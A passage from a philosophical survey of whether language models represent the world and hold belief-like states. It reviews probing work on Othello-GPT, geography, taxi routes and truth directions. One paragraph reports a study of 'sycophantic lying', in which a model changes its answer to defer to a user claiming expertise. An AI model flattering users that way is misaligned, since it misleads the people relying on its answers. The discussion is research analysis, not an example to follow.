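Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything or have any conception of truth. A frog's state can be about a fly, though few people would say that the frog judges that there is a fly. A sceptic could therefore accept that the France value is about where cities are and still deny that the model grasps what France is. In their blog post, they also raise the possibility that the value's content might not match any human concept. Grouping cities by some mixture of language, climate and currency might have been more useful in training than grouping them by country, in which case a high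 value for Geneva might not be a mistake after all.

### Whether models represent appropriate text

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, starts from maps and scientific models, which people use to learn about something else. What a map represents might depend on what it resembles, what its user intends, or norms for using it. Norms can explain why an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, which is hard to explain by resemblance, and why someone who navigates Brussels with that map is misusing it, which is hard to explain by the user's intentions.

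Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers construct. They remove duplicated passages, insults and sexual vocabulary from the training text. They also filter out low-quality text, judging quality by its resemblance to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and then tune the model towards the behaviour they want. Ruyant thinks that someone who talks with a chatbot is taking part in a fiction.

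If this is right, the France value helps the model represent what an appropriate answer about Lyon would be. But the value could also be about where Lyon is. Ruyant asks what a whole model represents for its users, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its internal states are about regardless of any user. Similarly, a specimen answer for a geography exam represents what a good candidate would write, but the teacher who wrote it had beliefs about France. And if a model's makers count an answer about Geneva as appropriate only when it is true, whether the answer is appropriate depends partly on where Geneva is.

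In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler connects designers' aims to function more directly. On this view, the designers' intentions give the model a "proper function", a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. That function could set a standard of correctness for the model's answers even if its raters were careless. But nobody designed the France value, so it would have a function of this kind only by contributing to true answers.

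### Borrowed standards

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a form of selection and that text carries traces of the world, but denies that this is enough to connect a model's states to things. Part of the objection is that people correct the model, rather than its own dealings with the world. A frog that snaps at nothing goes hungry, so its prey detector survives only if it helps the frog catch food, whereas a model's states survive if people approve of its text. The raters are connected to the world, but they give the model only a score.

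The formula for preference training supports the point about the score, but a reward given by a person can still select for states that detect something in the world. A sniffer dog gets its treats from a handler, yet its training selects states that detect drugs, provided the handler knows where the drugs are and doesn't reveal their location. Such training can go wrong, as it did with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He had learned to respond to slight movements his questioners made when he reached the right number, and he usually failed when they didn't know the answer. Preference training could likewise select for what raters expect to read, so it matters whether they check the facts.

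Cojocariu's second argument is that a model's internal states don't respond to changes in the things they are supposed to be about. The sniffer dog example doesn't address this, because the dog can smell the drugs. The frog's detector stops firing when a fly leaves, but nothing that happens in Lyon changes the France value. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them, but the model keeps generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on what the settlers write. Similarly, if Nice became part of Italy tomorrow, the France value for Nice would stay high.

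This doesn't show that the value is only about text. A person cut off from the news would also go on thinking that Nice was in France, and would be wrong about Nice. Cojocariu compares a model to a map drawn from other maps, but such a map can still be a map of France, and it is wrong if it puts Geneva there. Cojocariu could better reply that the person without news has had direct contact with many other things. On Cojocariu's account, a child forms a connection to cats by meeting them, before learning the word "cat". This is close to Harnad's claim that some words need grounding in the learner's own perception and action, and it too leaves unexplained why a learner can't borrow that starting point from other people.

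Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a strong enough mastery of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière have to accept a similar conclusion, since the network that matched an assistant by luck would give all the same answers. On their account, evidence about the France value would have to include the training records, which might show whether the raters compared answers about cities and whether they checked them. Those records would not help on Cojocariu's account, because the model itself never encountered a city.

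## Experiments on what text-trained models recover of the world

Testing whether a network carries and uses information about a world is easiest when that world is simple and its true state is known at every step, as in a board game.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board, because a disc may change colour many times.

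Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. The moves were random but legal, and the network received no rules or picture of a board. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on games that never used one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

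They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black discs from white, while the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

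To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network scored against the same altered boards. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

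The Othello-GPT results are about as strong as evidence gets that a model contains information about its domain and uses it. Millière and Buckner say Othello-GPT has a world model in a minimal sense, meaning an internal structure that mirrors relations in its domain and that its success depends on. They see no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves.

Later work suggests that the network tracks the board with a large collection of local rules, such as "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". Such a rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules have to correct it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules automatically and found that short decision trees closely described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. They also switched off the units that respond to a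 particular pattern of discs. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the corresponding move fell almost to zero in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the network's predictions, but it has other ways of reaching the same ones.

The patchwork of rules seems compatible with Othello-GPT having a real model of the game, though some people take it to show that there is none. A conventional program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and the rules in Othello-GPT contribute to a representation of the board that researchers can read with probes and edit. The patchwork is better evidence that this representation is imperfect and not always needed. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game the network often settles on the legal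 moves before it has worked out the whole board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) reported that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at the 58th move. The paper's probes could also detect from the network's activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke.

The basic finding holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board and similar features of it.

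### Places and dates

Researchers can compare the activations of a language model trained on ordinary text with real geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each one's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.46 for locations within New York City. Probes could also estimate when historical figures had died and when books, songs and films had come out.

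Because the probe is itself trained on coordinates, the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving every place in one country out of the probe's training. The probe then tended to put that country in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of the world and that the probe learns to convert it into our coordinates.

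That conversion matters for the mirror-world argument. If we trained the probe on longitudes with east and west exchanged, it would fit exactly as well, because only the sign of its weights would need to change. The layout therefore comes from the model, but the researchers determine which side of it is east.

Word statistics are also enough to recover a rough map. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had already used them to estimate the relative positions of large American cities from newspapers, which works because cities near each other tend to appear in similar contexts. A recovered map can also be poor even when R² is fairly high. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to recover coordinates from a network trained on the positions of planets, with an R² of 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using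 those coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

The space and time probes are good evidence that language models carry information about where places are. They are much weaker evidence that models use an internal map than the Othello experiments are, because a probe alone can't show that a model uses the information it carries.

### Routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is not always evidence that a network tracks the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

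They therefore proposed a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same moves can follow both, so a network that tracks positions should accept the same continuations after each.

The researchers applied this test to networks trained on simulated taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each journey listed a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were nearly the shortest, and a third from random wandering. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by the routes of the network trained on random wandering, it contained streets running in impossible directions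 and flyovers that don't exist.

The networks also handled detours badly. In the hardest version of this test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. The table gives the share of journeys that remained valid, the score on the same-position test, and a later measurement from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026).

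| Training routes | Same-position score (maximum 1) | Valid journeys, 10% of turns replaced | Valid journeys, 75% replaced | Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 4% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 100% | 51% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the third network was very far from recovering the true map. Beckmann and colleagues disputed this in September 2026. They could identify almost every intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the network's record of the taxi's position, changing it to a different intersection one step from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they used the activation pattern for a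 random intersection.

The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, including 94 pairs that had failed the same-position test. In every pair, the activations after both routes identified the correct intersection, so the network's errors came later. Beckmann and colleagues trace these errors to crowding, meaning that the patterns for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the network's activations. On long journeys far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can dominate. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of successful journeys in their detour test from 63% to 72%.

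This reply is convincing for the third network. The strange map showed the network's mistakes rather than what it had stored, although the modest gain from strengthening the signal suggests that getting lost was only part of the problem. The reply doesn't work for the other two networks, which learned few intersections reliably because they were trained on journeys that always take the quickest route and reveal little about the side streets.

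Vafa and colleagues found the same difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, but one trained on tournament games usually failed to treat as equivalent two openings that led to the same board. This matters for language models because people write for a purpose, just as tournament players choose moves for one, and leave out much that a random sample would contain. The comparison is only suggestive, because training text is far larger and more varied than a collection of tournament games.

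The researchers also tested language models directly, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1. Current models reason much better than GPT-4, so the score is now useful mainly as a warning that a system can reach the right answers without keeping consistent track of a situation.

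### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network can take what it learned in one task and apply it to another. They trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did this well even for systems it had never encountered. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, which was to state the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. By Newton's law,

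F = GMm/r²

where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had already learned something equivalent to this law should need only a few examples. Instead it predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for an equation that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

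They ran similar tests on Othello networks, training them further on made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, as if different boards with the same legal moves were identical. A network may therefore contain a decodable representation of the board and still not rely on it when learning something new.

Liu and colleagues have since explained much of the original network's failure on orbits. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that tokens 3,500 and 3,501 stood for neighboring positions. When they gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, its activations came to represent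 gravitational forces. The failure was therefore not a general limit on what prediction can teach. But the researchers chose the restriction because they knew that a planet's next position depends only on its most recent ones, so the network had some help in finding Newton's law.

A missing force law does not obviously count against a grasp of planets, because someone can think about an object without having the best theory of it. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and he made judgments about Mars. The orbit experiments are evidence about how deep a network's information goes and how well it transfers.

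### Smell, movement and colour

Text might be a poor source of information about how things look, smell and feel. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings covered qualities such as pleasantness, and others covered how much people experience a thing through each of the senses or by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands or feet.

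The models agreed with people most on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement features. Models that were also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual features, which suggests that the gap came at least partly from the training data.

These ratings are a limited measure of what a model has learned about flowers or footballs. The question "How much do you experience this by smell?" is about the respondents' own experience, and few people write down how much a concept involves their feet. Someone could misjudge the average rating and still know what a football is.

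Research on people blind from birth helps clarify what a lack of sensory information implies. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked 20 such people and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on colour if they had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. Their errors suggested that they had instead inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

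A second experiment tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of colour. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way, even for invented objects. They thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations.

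Nobody would conclude that the blind participants had no grasp of bananas or could not judge a banana to be yellow, so the gaps that Xu and colleagues found don't show that language models lack a grasp of flowers. But the comparison doesn't show that models have one either, because blind people have held bananas, which is the kind of direct grounding that Harnad says text-trained models lack. Models may also have the opposite pattern of strengths, since they were trained on many statements that bananas are yellow. Comparing how models and blind people reason about unfamiliar objects would be more informative, because remembered descriptions would not help.

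Text also contains some of the structure of colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared text-trained models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional space of perceived colours. Li and colleagues, citing this work, note that the two were geometrically similar.

### Do text and images lead to the same structure?

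Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this resemblance is part of a general trend. They argued that as networks improve, those trained on text and those trained on images represent the same things in increasingly similar ways, because both kinds of data come from the same world.

They tested this with about 1,000 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. Language models that predicted text better generally overlapped more with the vision models. The best score was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, whereas chance would give about 0.01.

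Several groups have since questioned how much this shows. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, found that whether similar structures emerge depends on the data, especially on how much information the two sources share. A match is more likely when the text is a caption that closely describes the picture than when it is ordinary prose. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

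A more damaging problem is that the overlap fell substantially when Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection from about a thousand items to millions. In a small collection, a picture of a terrier may have only a few other dogs near it, so the two models can match just by grouping dogs together. In a large one, they match only if they place the same terriers closest to each other. The remaining overlap reflected broad categories more than fine detail, and newer language models did not continue the earlier trend. The claim that text and images lead to the same representation now looks too strong, but a shared coarse structure is well supported.

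### What a match could settle

A shared structure might help to fix what words refer to. Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But suppose it had worked out from the messages how closely related three words are, and was then shown three unlabelled pictures and could measure how similar they look. It might then match the words to the pictures by pairing the most closely related words with the most similar pictures.

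| Pair of words | Distance in text | Pair of pictures | Distance in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| coconut, banana | 1 | second, third | 1 |
| banana, rope | 2 | first, third | 2 |
| coconut, rope | 3 | first, second | 3 |

There are six ways to pair three words with three pictures, and only one preserves all the distances. "Coconut" has to go with the second picture, "banana" with the third and "rope" with the first. The octopus could label the row without anyone telling it which word goes with which object.

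In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) used real vision and language models and could often match categories of pictures with words from distances alone. They also developed a way to select sets of categories that were especially likely to match, so the result shows that such matching is possible but not that it works for any vocabulary.

This partially answers Putnam's argument that we could shuffle what all our words stand for and keep every sentence true. The shuffled interpretations exist, but most do not preserve the similarities that perception picks up. The method has two limits. First, if coconuts and bananas were equally distant from rope, swapping them would preserve every distance, as swapping east and west does in the mirror world. Second, even a perfect match relies on the pictures. Once the octopus has some pictures, it can use the distances between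 words to choose the right one, but those distances don't give it any contact with coconuts beforehand.

A text-trained model is like the octopus before anyone shows it the row. A match would show that the model has enough information for a little perception to connect most of its words to things. It would not settle whether the words are already connected, because that depends on which theory of reference is correct.

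### Having information about an object and grasping it

Most of these experiments, including the space and time probes, the concept ratings and the comparisons with images, measure how much information about the world text-trained models have picked up and how accurate it is. They are strong evidence against the idea that such models learn only which words go together, if that idea is meant to rule out learning facts about the world. But a sceptic can accept all the results and still say that the models lack a grasp of the objects the information is about.

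The Othello and taxi experiments come closer to showing grasp. Evans requires that a thinker be able to tell an object apart from all others, and part of this is recognizing it when one reaches it by a different route. The taxi network trained on random wandering does something like this, since its activations represented the same intersection after two different journeys and guided its next turn.

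Even so, the mirror-world argument applies to this network, because journeys through another city with the same street plan would have produced the same network. Othello is different because a square on its board, like the number three in Evans's example, seems to be only a position in a structure, so a network that tracks the structure has little else to learn. For bridges and cities, the experiments do not help settle the dispute between Evans and his critics.

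Having information about an object and grasping it might also differ in what happens when the object changes. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a system's states can be about something even if the system cannot detect and repair a new error about it. If the city closed a street tomorrow, the taxi network would keep sending people down it. A person who had moved away might make the same mistake, but could be corrected.

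Judging requires more than grasping what words are about. When Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's activations to flip a disc in its record of the board, the network predicted legal moves for a board that had never existed. A player asked to suppose that the disc was white would do the same without judging that it was. The experiment shows that the network uses its record of the board, but not whether that record works as a judgment or only as a supposition.

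## Whether anything inside a model works as affirming or denying

A reader can understand "The bridge is closed" equally well in a novel or a traffic bulletin, but only the bulletin gives the reader a reason to take another road. A base model can continue either text plausibly just by estimating which words are likely to come next. For the model also to take the bulletin as true, something inside it would have to distinguish the statements it accepts from those it merely finds likely, and that difference would have to affect what it writes next.

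How likely people are to write a statement doesn't always match whether it is true. People often repeat a popular superstition even though it is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written down the correct distance between two obscure villages. An internal state that tracked likelihood would rank the superstition higher, while one that tracked truth would rank the distance higher. Researchers can look for such a state with the tools they used on Othello-GPT, once they can say what would count as finding it.

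### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it some level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They set four conditions for calling such a tag belief-like, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

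The first is accuracy, which means the tags should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as the locations of large cities. Herrmann and Levinstein don't think every belief has to be true. They require accuracy because we credit a system with beliefs partly to explain its success, and tags that were mostly wrong would not explain it. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

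The second condition is coherence. If the model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change its tag. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model would not tag both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough by itself, because a consistent record of an imaginary world would also be coherent.

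Uniformity means that the same way of reading the tags works across subjects such as cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject might still track it, but researchers couldn't read its tags on a new subject.

The last condition, use, is that the tag should affect the model's output as a belief would. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the tag for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the tag was functioning at least partly as a belief. This is harder to test than the use of a board position in Othello, because the right effect depends on other factors. For example, accurate beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, but lead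 them to say opposite things.

Together these conditions exclude most suppositions. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that a disc is white may reason coherently from that, but people's suppositions are not generally accurate. The conditions don't exclude a tag for what a good encyclopaedia would say, because on settled facts that tag would always match a tag for truth.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

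To look for such tags, researchers train probes on a model's activations for statements they know to be true or false. A linear probe calculates a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The probe classifies the statement as true if s is above zero. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

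In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes (small neural networks in their case) that were accurate on their own datasets, which contained no negated statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues, which looked for a direction whose classifications were consistent rather than correct, also failed on negations.

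These failures don't show that the models had no truth tag, because the probes may have mixed it up with something else. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) describes a later finding, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, that truth takes up two directions and not one. Let g be a direction along which true statements differ from false ones whether or not they contain "not", and let k be a direction along which the difference reverses when they do. True affirmative statements then differ from false ones by an amount proportional to g + k, and true negated statements differ from false ones by an amount proportional to g − k. A simple probe that uses the difference between the average true and the average false statement, and that has only affirmative examples to learn from, will learn g + k. Its success on negated statements depends on

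(g + k) · (g − k) = |g|² − |k|²

where |g| and |k| are the lengths of g and k. If k is longer than g, the result is negative, and the probe gets negated statements backwards. This may be why, as Millière and Buckner report, some of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested did worse than chance on negated statements.

Probes might also succeed by picking up clues in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this for a well-known set of results by Marks and Tegmark. A classifier given the words but no activations did little better than chance on most of the datasets, so wording does not explain the probes' success there, though it may explain one of their failures. When probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another were tested on statements that said "smaller" instead, one type of probe was right 7% of the time and another 55%, while the words-only classifier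 was never right. A probe that only checked whether the bigger number came first would also be wrong every time, and the 7% probe had probably learned something close to that.

The most favourable results come from more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in these models but not in weaker ones. It also found that probes trained only on simple statements worked on logical combinations of them and on question answering. It did not establish whether the models use these directions.

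### How stable the truth signal is

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of statement, about definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). This is good evidence of uniformity across the types, but including fiction makes it harder to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true, although people who accept it as an account of the novel don't think it happened. A direction that separates true from false statements about both Frodo and the boiling point of water seems closer to representing "correct according to the relevant source" than "this is how the world is".

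The same probes scored only about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. But a student who defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed their mind. If the model did too, a truth probe should rate the new answer as true, and we would expect a score near 0.5. When the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets together, they did find a direction that worked on every dataset, including this one. That shows that the activations differ when the model gives way to the user, but not that the model still accepts its first answer.

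The steering results fit less well with the idea of a single truth tag. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along directions specific to one type of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the most general direction, which best meets the condition of uniformity, made the model perform slightly worse, so that direction did poorly on the condition of use.

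Other studies have found that the signal depends on a statement's wording and context. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), true and false statements become harder to separate as rewording makes them less like the text a model trained on. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that adding context changes the truth direction, and that the change varies by layer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two categories, true and false, partly relied on spurious patterns, while probes with a third category for statements that are neither did substantially better.

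A model's stated answers can be much less stable than these internal signals. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing the models a list of 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities it had accepted before. When the list was about places from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the figure was 27%.

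Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which they only relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the probe. Fewer than 8% of true statements lost their status as true in any subject, which means that true statements remain easy to separate from false ones under the new labels. This doesn't show that the models went on believing true statements while denying them, because the models in this version were not given the invented statements before the true ones. To find out whether an internal verdict stays the same after the invented statements, researchers would have to read it while those statements are in the prompt.

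Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think such instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. They find the case for internal representations strong but leave open whether the models have beliefs. In reply to the threat, they suggest that each conversation could produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the beliefs are stable but the model doesn't always say what it believes. The first reply makes beliefs very short-lived, though perhaps no more so than judgments a person makes and forgets during a meeting. The second needs evidence from inside the model, because otherwise it could excuse any inconsistency.

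Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by Grace Helton that bears on the sceptic's second premise, that a judging thinker would tend to give up a content on finding it false. Helton holds that nobody has a belief unless they can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's connections stop changing once people are using it, so it might seem unable to revise anything. They answer that models do adjust to new information within a conversation, even if they lose it afterwards. The experiment with invented cities suggests a different worry, that models may revise too easily and for poor reasons.

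"Belief" may also be the wrong word for a state that has only some of these features. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by David Chalmers for what he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a content, such as believing that the bridge is closed or hoping that it is. Chalmers suggests looking for generalised versions of these attitudes, which need not share every feature of the human ones. This is sensible, but it postpones the question of judgment, because someone will still have to decide whether a generalised attitude is enough like taking something to be true.

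### One axis for "good" and "true"

Researchers supply the labels for truth probes, but Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, started from a model's own verdicts on questions of value. They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version the model answered A to support the statement or B to oppose it, and in another it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, on 134 statements chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

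At layer 28 of 48, the main direction accounted for 26% of the variation in the activations. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision, and no other component correlated above 0.3. The direction from the ratings was similar to the one from the letters, with a correlation of 0.76.

Lu and colleagues then looked for the main direction in tasks unrelated to social values. In one, the model classified single words as positive or negative, and in another it said whether claims about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong. Positions along the original axis correlated with positions along each task's own axis at 0.96 for words, 0.995 for the alphabet and 0.99 for simple sums such as "1+2=4". The researchers named their direction the valence-assent axis because it seemed to cover both what is good (valence) and what the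 model accepts as true (assent).

These figures overstate how similar the axes are. If a space had only two dimensions, and every statement the model accepts were at (1, 1) and every statement it rejects were at (−1, −1), the statements' positions along the horizontal axis would match their positions along the vertical axis perfectly, even though the axes are at right angles. Any two axes that both separate the two groups will give a high correlation. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes themselves, the correlations were 0.56 for words and 0.64 for the alphabet. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a correlation close to zero, so the overlap is substantial, but "good" and "true" do not share a single direction.

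The researchers next tested whether the axis affects what the model does. They steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations:

h ← h + aV

where V is the axis and a sets the strength and sign of the push. A positive push made the model judge news headlines more favourably. It also made the model more likely to choose the positive word from a pair such as "correct" and "incorrect", with an average slope of 0.80 over 80 pairs. For 20 neutral pairs, such as "apple" and "banana", the slope was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.08. This null result is informative because the interval is narrow enough to rule out an effect anywhere near 0.80. Steering did not simply disturb the model's choices in general.

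In some experiments, the model had to reason before answering. When steered towards the false answer that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first. On a question about toads and frogs, it listed their differences when steered towards "no" and pointed out that they belong to the same group of animals when steered towards "yes". Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that full-strength steering towards the false answer multiplied the odds of a coherent argument from false claims, relative to a sound argument, by about 11 in the alphabet task and 19 on factual questions. All eight assistants they tested produced more such arguments on the factual questions when steered this way.

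So the axis affects not only the final word but also which facts the model cites and whether it states them correctly, much as a person's prior conviction can affect how they weigh evidence. But a debater who has to defend a motion also selects facts to suit it, without believing it. The steering experiments fit the view that the model is committed to a conclusion, but that commitment could be a judgment or only the side the model is arguing.

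### Assent or a positive answer

The researchers took the axis from activations just before the answer, so it might encode the answer the model is about to give rather than whether the model accepts the statement. It can't encode a particular letter, because it also affected ratings, the words "right" and "wrong", and freely written conclusions. It could still encode something like "give the positive answer", whatever form that answer takes.

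Lu and colleagues provide some evidence on this. For the alphabet task, they compared how well the axis predicted each model's own answers with how well it predicted the truth. The table gives AUROC scores for four of the eight models.

| Model | Share of answers correct | Axis as predictor of the model's answer | Axis as predictor of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
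| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

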